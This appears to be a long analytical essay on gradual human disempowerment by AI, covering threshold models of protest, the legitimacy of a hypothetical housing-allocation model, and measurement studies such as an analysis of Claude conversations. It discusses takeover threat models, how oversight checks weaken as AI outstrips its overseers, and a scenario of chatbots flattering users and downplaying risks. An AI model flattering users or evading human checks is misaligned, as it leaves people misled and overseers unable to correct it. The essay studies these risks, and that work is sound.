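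In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The same thing can happen with more realistic crowds. Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people in a hundred end up rioting. If it is 13, nearly everybody does.

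The two crowds in the square are almost identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. It is therefore risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. Quiet is weak evidence of consent, just as a riot is weak evidence that most people were angry to begin with.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter didn't test his model on real events. They also note that people in the model follow their thresholds exactly, whereas real people sometimes join early or hang back for no good reason. They simulated groups whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation.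 When people departed from them about 3 per cent of the time, practically every group of that size reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained hard to predict.

If real crowds behave like this, a long period without protest in a large population is somewhat better evidence of contentment than a short one, because someone will eventually protest before their threshold is reached. But that protest can only spread if others know about it. For example, an applicant who shouts at a clerk on Tuesday has no effect on applicants who get their letters on Thursday and don't hear about it. And if most people's thresholds are very high, a few impulsive people won't set off a wider protest.

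### Seven conditions that favour quiet

The experiments and cases suggest several conditions under which people would be less likely to resist.

| Condition | Why people would be quiet | What would break it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is small and useful | They approve of each step or miss the overall change | A step that visibly takes something away, or news of all the steps at once | Fair for single steps; none for a sequence |
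| Humans stay nominally in charge | They don't notice who decides | Proof that the humans hardly ever change a decision | Good for single decisions; none for whole governments |
| Harms are scattered | They can't find one another | Harm to many people on one day, or somebody who collects cases | Fair; a few well-documented cases |
| Leaving is costly | They put up with it | A usable alternative | Mixed |
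| Skills and comparisons have disappeared | They can't tell that anything is wrong | People who still make some of the decisions independently | Weak to fair |
| Organisers depend on the same systems | They can't coordinate | Other ways to communicate and raise money | Very weak |
| Institutions no longer need cooperation | Resistance has no effect | Courts, votes or human staff that can still stop the system | Weak; mostly analogy |

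People could fail to notice small steps partly because life may improve at first. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do them all. Workers in such an economy would be getting richer just before they lost their bargaining power, so they might see little reason to protest in time. The finding that people object less to AI that advises than to AI that acts gives some indirect support to the idea that small steps could go unnoticed.

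Experiments provide direct evidence that even minimal human review can make an algorithm's decision seem as fair as a human's. Kulveit and colleagues imagine this kind of nominal human control in a parliament, where politicians still vote but ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law says. Voters may be harder to satisfy than the participants in those experiments, because the government's opponents can point out how much politicians rely on AI.

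The threshold model helps explain why it matters whether harms are scattered. On the morning of England's exam results, even students who would resist only if many others did soon had enough people to join, whereas Australians who received their debt notices one by one mostly didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues expect leaving to become harder as more of social life runs through AI. Eventually people without AI might be unable to do some things, much as few people can deal with a court without a lawyer. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can't leave have more reason to complain, and that an organisation may keep the peace by letting its most dissatisfied members leave. The refused visa applicants in Canada had nowhere else to apply, but they kept quiet because a complaint seemed useless and another refusal could hurt them. Being unable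 to leave easily probably keeps people quiet only when complaining is also risky or pointless.

Skills could disappear before AI takes over a task. A student who expects AI to do accountancy in ten years won't train as an accountant, and companies won't pay to train her. Each of these choices makes it harder to manage without AI later. The observational study of colonoscopies in Poland is the best evidence that existing skills decline. Losing human judgments to compare with the AI's matters just as much. England's students knew what grades their teachers expected, but a resident in the housing office's tenth year would have no human ranking to compare with the model's.

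The condition about organisers is almost pure speculation. A tenants' group might write its leaflets with a chatbot, reach its members through an algorithmically ranked feed, and rely on journalists who do the same. A company or government that controlled those systems could make protest harder without banning it, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will use AI to predict and prevent unrest. But depending on a system doesn't always silence people. Many use social media to complain about the companies that run it.

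The last condition is central to the argument about disempowerment, and it is clearest in the use of force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed police and soldiers waiting for them did not attack. A government with automated forces would not need willing troops. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It also explains that armies might automate anyway because a general who kept slower human operators could appear irresponsible.

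The comparison with oil states is weaker than it first appears. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. So a state that stops needing its citizens' money may still answer to them if it already has strong democratic institutions. But every oil state has still needed human officials and soldiers, so none shows what would happen if a state needed neither.

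### The case that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that writers on gradual disempowerment treat the public as passive and describe only feedback loops that make matters worse. Jedlička argues that a realistic account would include the loops that slow AI down, such as protest, regulation and the reactance of people who feel their freedom is threatened. It would also allow for countries taking different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

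English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees the start of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and strikes over AI in the creative industries. The workers most at risk from AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. People might even act before very advanced AI exists, because they expect it. If this reaction became strong enough to change the course of AI development, it would be what Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

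A theory in which nobody objects would already be wrong. Three-quarters of Americans in a YouGov poll wanted more regulation of AI, and the EU has passed an AI law, though it has postponed many of the rules.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument can hold even if people object, as long as the objections fail. Historically, the results of such objections are mixed. The British government crushed the Luddites. The Swing rioters did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Hollywood's screenwriters did better still, striking for 148 days in 2023 and winning a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. They won because studios couldn't make new programmes without writers, so their victory is evidence that people do resist, but also that their success depends on being needed. It doesn't show what writers could win from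 a studio that no longer needed them.

Differences between countries might not help for long either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which limit AI to protect their people's influence would fall behind, so the strongest economies would be those where people have the least influence.

Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Kuran's theory would predict this pattern. It makes the disagreement hard to settle by observation, because twenty years without unrest would fit both a public that had permanently lost its influence and one that was about to revolt.

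### Would a few people keep the power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI could enable coups, doubts that everyone would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, Davidson agrees that people might stop earning wages but argues that humans would still own the AI companies. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. People with money would also still decide which films and songs succeed, even if AI made them all.

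Davidson can't see how the leaders of the most powerful states and companies would lose control if their AI systems were honest and did what they were told. These leaders could ask whether they were heading for disaster, and they would be few enough to agree to stop it. Davidson expects power to end up with a small elite instead. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

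David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems in people's favour. An honest AI adviser might correctly tell each company that automation will ruin everyone in the end, but that the company will go bankrupt sooner if it holds back while its rivals automate. How serious this problem is depends on whether better advice also makes agreements easier to reach and enforce, as Davidson hopes.

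Duvenaud also doubts that owning things is enough to keep power. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points to England's aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also cites kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads, but they are a poor example of quiet decline, since the English beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. The aristocrats are a better example because they could still live comfortably while their share of the country's wealth and influence shrank.

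Most people lose power whether it goes to AI systems or to the people who own them, so the difference may matter little to them, but it could affect whether they resist. Albanians who objected to Diella knew that Edi Rama was responsible for it, and an elite that openly profited from AI would give people somebody to blame. Owners who wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to present decisions as the output of a neutral system.

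After making his objections, Davidson builds the most convincing version of the argument he can, and in it people approve. Many companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks, and users prefer these systems to more truthful ones. Users come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims, partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing, and they hear warnings as attacks on their status. This resembles the power that Lukes described, except that nobody in particular has to exercise it. Deference would also feel most legitimate in this version.

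Davidson's remaining objection is that gradual problems leave time to respond, and that people will understand them better once they appear and will have better AI to help. This seems a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but it holds only while people can still respond. In its fourth year, the housing office could hire five caseworkers and have the other seven teach them to rank applicants, but by its twentieth it might have nobody left who had ever ranked applicants.

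## Does acceptance that nobody chose make an authority rightful?

In Davidson's most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, people approve of AI's authority while they lose their own influence. Suppose that by the housing office's tenth year nearly everyone in the city thinks it ranks applicants properly. A defender of the model could then argue:

1. People accept the model's authority over who gets a flat.
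2. If people accept an authority, it is legitimate.
3. So the model's authority is legitimate.

If "legitimate" means perceived legitimacy, the sense that interested Weber, the second premise is true by definition, as long as "accept" means more than "tolerate". But then the conclusion only repeats that people approve. If "legitimate" means normative legitimacy, the conclusion matters a great deal, and the second premise needs a defence.

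Stone and Mittelstadt think that writers on automated decisions often confuse being accepted with being rightful. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, and she could say so knowing that most people disagree. An applicant who wonders whether the office has a right to rank her would have to look at the law, at how the office treats people, and at who gave it the job, because her own belief that it has the right wouldn't settle the question. Public opinion can be a rough guide to such things, but Stone and Mittelstadt consider it a poor one for automated systems, which are often secret and tend to look objective.

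They find a similar confusion about accuracy and fairness, using three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who is entitled to hold it. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how a decision-maker uses power. They don't settle who should have it, just as being good with money doesn't entitle anyone to run a friend's finances. There can also be good reason to let a government with no right to rule keep using some of its power, as when South Africa's apartheid government enforced the law against murder. So a perfectly fair ranking could come from someone with no right to impose it, and switching it off immediately could still be a mistake.

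### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

One way to defend the second premise is to treat acceptance as consent. The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". On this view, majority decisions bind everyone because everyone agreed to join a community that decides by majority.

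Few people remember agreeing to be governed. According to Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, Locke argued that people consent tacitly by choosing to live in a society. He thought even a traveller on a country's highway consents to its laws while she is there. By that reasoning, the applicant consented to the ranking when she applied for a flat.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume made two objections to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. Notes from Pomona College set them out separately. First, staying implies consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice, and those born under a king generally think they owe him obedience anyway. Second, many people can't leave, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents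 to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left.

Both objections apply to the applicant. She doesn't know that a model ranks her, so she can't think its use depends on her choice, and no other office has flats to offer. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so consent is least likely to be valid among those who most need what the system hands out. One person's consent also can't cover effects on others. Data from one applicant might lead the model to lower another's score, and the first applicant has no right to consent to that for the second.

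Hume also noticed that people often obey a ruler willingly because they already believe he has a right to rule. The subjects of an old dynasty obey gladly because they think its long possession of power has given it that right, so their consent can't be what created it. Similarly, an applicant who accepts her place because she thinks the office is entitled to rank her is acting on a belief that the office already has that right, and she may be wrong.

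However, Hume also gives the second premise some support, because he argues in the same essay that general opinion is the only standard in moral questions. If he is right, lasting and widespread acceptance might be the best evidence of rightfulness available. But Hume was appealing to what people across "all nations and all ages" think can create a duty to obey. One city's opinion of one office, formed without knowing how the office works, is much weaker evidence.

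### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory doesn't require consent. It normally justifies an authority by how well it helps people act on reasons they already have. The caseworkers have reason to house the neediest first. If they would do this better by following the model than by deciding for themselves, the model passes Raz's main test, even if nobody chose it.

This is probably the best hope for an AI authority that nobody chose. But it doesn't help the second premise, because acceptance plays no part in the test. A useless authority would fail it no matter how popular it was.

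Raz also put limits on such authority. It can vary from person to person. In one of his examples, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although other people are. A caseworker who has spent twenty years with victims of domestic violence might likewise have no duty to follow the model's decisions about them. The authority also doesn't extend to matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, such as whom to marry.

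*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains another limit. On Raz's account, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning, but they do have to be able to assess its track record. The housing office has no such record.

People can accept an authority and still reject its obvious errors. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would know without doing the sum again. Similarly, a caseworker could reject a score that puts a dead man at the top of the queue without claiming to be better at ranking than the model. But if the model slightly undervalued every family with a sick child, the caseworker couldn't tell without redoing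 the ranking.

The hardest question for Raz's theory here is whose reasons the model serves. The applicant at number thirty has a reason to want a flat. To justify its authority over her, the office has to argue that she also has a reason to accept a fair scheme that puts others first. That is plausible, but people disagree about which schemes are fair. If they can't agree on what counts as urgent, there may be no agreed task that the model does better than they do.

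### Experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people have authority because they know better. Someone can admit that an expert is right and still ask what makes the expert the boss. Estlund argued that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People could reasonably object to any proposed group of expert rulers on the grounds that it might have biases nobody had yet detected. The same objection applies to a model trained on past decisions.

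Raz's defenders could say that his theory already allows for this, because it requires more than knowledge and leaves some decisions to the individual. A doctor may know best, but her patient still decides whether to have the operation. But applicants for flats can't each decide the allocation for themselves, so someone has to decide for all of them. Estlund argues that being the most accurate candidate isn't enough to give someone that authority.

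Wisconsin's Supreme Court drew a similar line in a 2016 case that Rost discusses. It allowed judges to consult the risk-scoring tool COMPAS when sentencing, but it required warnings about the tool's limitations and did not allow the score to determine the sentence. Rost thinks courts can keep advising separate from deciding as long as judges can form their own view. The housing office kept the two separate in its first year but no longer did by its fourth.

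Estlund's argument that a refusal to consent sometimes has no effect is more helpful to the model's defenders. In his example, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. It would be wrong of him to refuse, so on Estlund's view she has authority over him whether or not he agrees. Defenders could argue that residents would likewise be wrong to reject a model that would save lives, so it doesn't matter that nobody asked them. The comparison fails for the housing office, at least on the facts so far, because nobody has shown that rejecting the model would be wrong, and the office had four years in which to hold a vote, while the flight attendant had no time for one.

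### Approval that the power itself produced

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power can't help to justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. For example, a government that jails its critics and writes the schoolbooks can't justify its rule by pointing to its popularity, because those methods produced it.

Taken literally, this would rule out too much, since democracies also run schools that teach children to approve of democracy. Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. A woman who realises that she learned to value elections at school can still consider the arguments for them, and will probably go on valuing them. An applicant who approves of the ranking because a caseworker signed her letter would have good reason to change her mind if she learned that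 the caseworker had approved it in a batch.

The caseworkers are a harder case. By year ten they may sincerely think that the model ranks better than they do, and they may be right, partly because it has done the ranking for so long that they have lost the skill. They might still think so after learning this history. Their approval is then decent evidence that the model is better than they are now, but it is no evidence that it was right to let them lose the skill.

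Critics could misuse the test, as they could Lukes's account of power, to dismiss any approval they dislike. The evidence that dependence leads to approval is too mixed to show that AI generally produces its own acceptance. In a particular case, the fairest way to apply the test is to tell people how they came to approve and see whether they still do. If they don't, their earlier approval no longer supports the authority, though it might still be rightful on other grounds.

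### Nobody chose the state either

A strong reply to the objection that nobody chose the model is that hardly anyone chose the state they live under. Most people become citizens at birth, and the state's laws bind them before they can read. Nor can its authority usually be traced to a choice by the founding generation. Hume observed that almost all governments on record began in conquest or usurpation, and that even the famous exceptions gave few people a say. In England's revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people changed the royal succession for nearly ten million. In ancient Athens, by Hume's estimate, less than a tenth of those who had to obey a law had ever voted for it. Even if everybody had voted, it is hard to see how they could have bound their great-grandchildren.

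The same is true of smaller authorities. Children don't choose their parents, and nobody in the city elected the twelve caseworkers. If an authority had to be chosen by the people under it, almost none would be rightful. Philosophical anarchists such as A. John Simmons more or less accept that existing states aren't rightful, though they allow that people often have other good reasons to obey the law. Someone who takes that view has no special complaint against AI. The model's defender can therefore say that the model is in the same position as most human institutions, because it began by accident, it does a job that somebody has to do, and people have got used to it.

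This reply seems right that an authority can be rightful even if nobody chose it at the start. Even Locke, who wanted government to rest on consent, described early families growing into kingdoms as sons took over from fathers and everyone "acquiesced, till time seemed to have confirmed it".

But the reply doesn't establish the second premise. It shows that an authority isn't wrongful just because nobody chose it, but not that acceptance makes an authority rightful. Hume argued that people have a duty to obey magistrates because society could not survive without them. That supports having some office to allocate flats, but not using this model, since the city managed without it for years.

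Perhaps an authority that nobody chose can become rightful over time. The law sometimes allows rights to arise this way. In England, someone who has walked across a neighbour's field for twenty years can gain a right of way, partly because people have come to rely on things as they are. However, the walker must have done it without force, permission or secrecy, so that the owner had a chance to object. Even after twenty years, the housing model would not meet this generous standard, because the people it ranked didn't know about it.

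People living under a state today might be able to leave it, contest its decisions or replace it, which could distinguish it from the model.

Being able to leave matters most when a service has competitors. A person who distrusts one chatbot can try another, but an applicant for emergency housing, like Hume's passenger who was carried aboard a ship asleep, has no realistic way to leave. Contesting a decision can correct one mistake without fixing its cause. Australian tribunals repeatedly cancelled individual Robodebts while the scheme continued. Being able to replace an authority is the most important of the three. Citizens of a democracy never chose to have a state, but they can dismiss the people who run it and change its laws.

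This fits the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom, which Rost also uses. For Pettit, people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, the residents' main complaint should be that nobody could have stopped the model from ranking people differently in year five, rather than where it ranked anyone in year four.

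A single voter has practically no power to replace a government, but voters can do it together and regularly do. They can't act together to replace a ranking that they don't know exists.

### What the powerful have to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that people who govern with computer systems must be able to explain their decisions to the whole political community, not just to the people affected. He reasons that their authority comes from the community, so the community must be able to tell whether they are staying within what it authorised.

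Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter he didn't drop. The town really did appoint her, but Lazar argues that she has no authority over the passer-by because nobody can establish this. The housing office has the opposite problem. An applicant can easily establish that the council employs the caseworker who signed her letter, but the caseworker didn't make the decision.

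Under the duty Lazar describes, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn what rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, who is responsible for it and who gave them the right to use it. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network. If publishing the details would let applicants cheat, officials could give them to elected representatives in confidence.

One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a mysterious drug that works over a well-understood one that doesn't. Lazar answers that patients can rely on clinical trials, have reason to trust their doctors, and want the same thing their doctors want. Governments that use AI often can't offer all three. The housing office could test some of the model's predictions, but its applicants are competing with one another and the finance department wants to save money, so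 they don't all want the same thing.

Lazar also thinks that a community which relies on reasoning it can't understand is less self-governing, even if things go well. He compares it to a person who runs her life by horoscopes and happens to be lucky. This seems too harsh as a general rule, because a city that builds a bridge doesn't lose its independence when the councillors can't follow the engineering. The comparison works better where the reasoning includes choices about values, such as who should get a flat first, because residents disagree about those choices but agree that a bridge should stay up.

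In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes automated systems "whose power over us we have automatically accepted", and doubts that the companies behind them have any right to that power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google supported contact-tracing apps that warned people without building a central database. This protected privacy, but health authorities could not combine the data with their own tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to public health authorities. The companies could reply that they were only deciding how their own products worked. That reply would be stronger if the authorities could have built an equally good app without them.

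Lazar expects AI systems to increasingly hold power themselves, rather than only serve as tools for people who hold it. He roughly defines a system as having power when it can substantially affect people, could act differently, and is not under anyone's effective control. Tracing such a system's authority back to the public would be very difficult, because the public would have nobody in charge to question or dismiss.

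### A ruler far abler than the ruled

Rost considers an AI that is much more capable than any human institution, and assumes almost everything else is favourable. The AI at least tries to do its job. A constitution limits it to certain tasks, humans may override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost then assesses its legitimacy and accountability, whether people can correct it, whether it dominates them, whether its role stays limited, and whether society could cope if it failed.

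The AI fails four of the six because of the gap in ability itself. Better institutions might deal with two of these failures by limiting the AI's role and by not depending on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and domination, would need new political theory.

The argument depends on a distinction between reasoning people can't see and reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Researchers may solve the first problem with better tools, but the second would remain. Rost compares the AI with a central bank, whose governors know more about money than most legislators do. Legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governors and replace them, and if one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a vastly superior AI, all the checks would weaken together, since each depends on overseers who can judge how well the AI is doing.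 Raz's test would become harder to apply for the same reason. The AI might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it.

Rost may underestimate how much people could check. An answer is often far easier to verify than to find, and a mathematician can follow a proof she would never have discovered. A superior AI might give reasons that people can check for many of its decisions. Rost expects that an AI limited to reasons people can follow would lose its advantage, but it need not if its advantage lies in finding those reasons. This objection works better for questions of fact than for questions of value, because there is no proof that a pregnant woman should come before a man leaving hospital. Rost's standard is also strict, since failing any one of the six conditions is enough to reject the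 AI, and existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all.

If Rost is right, acceptance would be the weakest evidence that a ruler's authority is rightful when the ruler is most capable. People might approve of a highly capable AI for good reasons or because it was skilled at winning approval, and they would have no independent way to tell which.

### Choosing afterwards

Suppose that in year five a journalist reveals how the ranking works, and the council wants to put things right. It can't go back and ask permission, but it may be able to authorise the arrangement now.

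Under the law of agency, if an agent signs a contract without permission, the person he claimed to act for can usually ratify it later. But the ratification generally doesn't bind her if she didn't know the important facts. The council's original vote fails the same test, because the paper described a routine renewal. Before a new vote, the council would need a plain account of what the model does, how rarely caseworkers overrule it and who has gained or lost.

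Such a vote could authorise the ranking from then on. It is less clear that the vote could make the earlier rankings rightful, because the council would be forgiving a wrong done to other people. Applicants who lost out in years two to four would still have a good claim to a fresh review.

Abiri proposes three principles for regulating AI, which the council could use as a checklist.

| Principle | What it asks | The office in year four | What the council could do |
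|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Does a body that people already recognise make the rules? | The vendor's engineers defined "urgent" | Debate and adopt its own definition, and set dates for revising it |
| Familiarity | Can ordinary people find the rules and foresee results well enough to act? | The form says that the office "may use automated tools" | Publish a short rulebook in plain language and a log of every change |
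| Contestation | Can people get a prompt, impartial second look and a remedy? | Applicants don't know what there is to contest | Have someone who hasn't seen the score review the file, with power to change the result |

Abiri offers these principles as ways to make people see authority as rightful. They therefore concern perceived legitimacy, and could make a bad system look good. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang which found that the forms of law made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to people in China, although rights weren't guaranteed and courts weren't independent. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules that don't constrain them and hold consultations that change nothing.

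The principles can also help to make an authority rightful, but only as far as they give people some power over it. Integration does this if the council can really change the definition of urgency, and contestation does it if reviewers sometimes move people up the queue. Familiarity gives residents no power by itself, though they would find it hard to use the other two without it. (Abiri means that people can learn the rules, not that they have simply got used to them.)

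A time limit could keep later residents from simply inheriting the council's choice. Hume remarked that if human generations replaced each other all at once, as those of silkworms and butterflies do, each could choose its own government. Because people are born and die continuously, there is no natural moment for a new generation to choose. An expiry date creates such a moment artificially, provided that the mandate lapses unless the council votes to renew it.

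Time limits on power have a mixed record. Roman dictators had to give up power after six months, and Rost recounts that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But Sulla later held the office without a fixed term, and Julius Caesar held it for life. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date means that people must decide whether to keep an arrangement, but they usually keep it if they already depend on it.

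Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, because it gives people equal influence over who holds power. They don't expect voters to settle technical questions. Parliaments authorise insurance companies and limit what they may do, but don't calculate premiums. Similarly, the council could decide what urgency means and what data the model may use, and leave the statistics to engineers. German constitutional law shows how strict such a system can be. According to Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a statute must explicitly authorise any interference with freedom or property, and officials must be appointed through a chain that begins with parliament. Delegating power to a private body needs a special justification, such as the body's expertise.

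An experiment by Engel and two colleagues raises doubt about how much people value having a say for its own sake. Participants earned money and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for more influence over which ones received it. The more influence they could get, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their taxes. But most expected the others to vote according to their own preferences, so the researchers concluded that participants mainly wanted influence to get the results they preferred.

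If that is typical, residents who liked the model's results might not miss having a say. This is evidence about people's motives, not about what they are entitled to. Caring about results is also a good practical reason to want a say, since the model may no longer suit residents after its next update.

A majority vote could authorise a cheap ranking that treats applicants badly, because most residents will never need emergency housing. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that social and economic inequality makes political influence unequal, and conclude that democratic authorisation can make an authority more or less legitimate, but not completely legitimate. The council could improve matters by including people who have applied for housing on the body that drafts the rules.

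Rost also points out that a series of proper votes can lead to something nobody voted for. If the housing model does well, the council might let it handle benefits, then school places, then care for the elderly. Each vote could be informed and democratic, and the city could still end up with one system making most of its important decisions about people. To authorise that outcome, councillors would have to vote on the whole arrangement as well as on each addition.

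The councillors would also have to be able to reject the model without being left with no ranking at all. Before the vote, the city would therefore have to hire more caseworkers, have them practise on real files and work out what it would cost to carry on without the model.

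## What signs could be monitored?

Before voting on whether to keep the model, the councillors would want to know how much of the ranking their caseworkers still decide. The office's routine figures, such as waiting times and files processed per week, wouldn't measure this. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, report that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how people lose the ability to shape collective decisions as AI takes over more of them.

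Researchers have got further with individuals, partly because chatbot companies can analyse what their users type.

### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic and three co-authors, analyses 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

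Researchers looked for three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential means that the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against her. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether she is a good person or whether her partner is "toxic". Action distortion potential means that she hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, as when she sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

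A small AI model discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of those given by human raters. That is a lenient test, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would be more than one level out only on the severe ones.

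Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred more than once in 10,000. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential. Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

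The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

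For the question of authority, the most useful part of the study is a scale for how far users place the chatbot above themselves.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal that she can contradict | "I disagree" |
| Mild | As an authority now and then, on particular subjects | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly, as having better judgment than her own | "you know better than me" |
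| Severe | As a master, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

This scale comes close to directly measuring algorithmic authority in everyday use. Severe cases were notably rarer than signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. But the scale counts only what users say outright. Under the grading instructions, a user who asks for help with 20 decisions but never calls the AI's judgment superior doesn't count as treating it as an authority. A caseworker who approved every score without comment would be rated "none". The scale also picked up some play-acting, including users who insisted that Claude call *them* master.

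To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Users were talking more about personal matters, but the share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the change of subject can't fully explain the increase.

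A change in who gives feedback might explain the rise. If a better model makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers will click thumbs down, and personal conversations will make up more of the remaining feedback. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

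Users also gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to the average conversation, for all three kinds of potential. This is worrying because companies train their models on people's preferences, and could end up encouraging what users later regret. Timing may explain some of the difference, though. The researchers compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, during which approval of all rated conversations rose from about 76 to 84 per cent and flagged ones became more common. Flagged conversations would therefore have scored above the average even if users liked them no better than other conversations from the same month.

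This evidence all comes from one company's customers, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was growing more dependent over time. They distinguish disempowerment from deference. Children reasonably defer to their parents, for example, and a sailor with satellite navigation loses nothing that matters by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Their figures therefore don't measure deference, which could increase a lot without the figures rising.

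### When more reliance is good news

The easiest signs to count are how many people use AI and how often they accept its recommendations. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why such counts mislead. If everybody lets AI write all their code, they may have lost control of something important or may just be getting more done.

To illustrate the problem, suppose that an independent panel later reassesses 1,000 files from each of the housing office's first two years, with plenty of time, and that its verdict counts as correct.

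| Per 1,000 cases | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model made | 80 | 50 |
| Errors that staff caught | 40 | 10 |
| Errors that passed | 40 | 40 |
| Share of errors that passed | 50% | 80% |
| Good scores that staff wrongly overrode | 160 | 40 |
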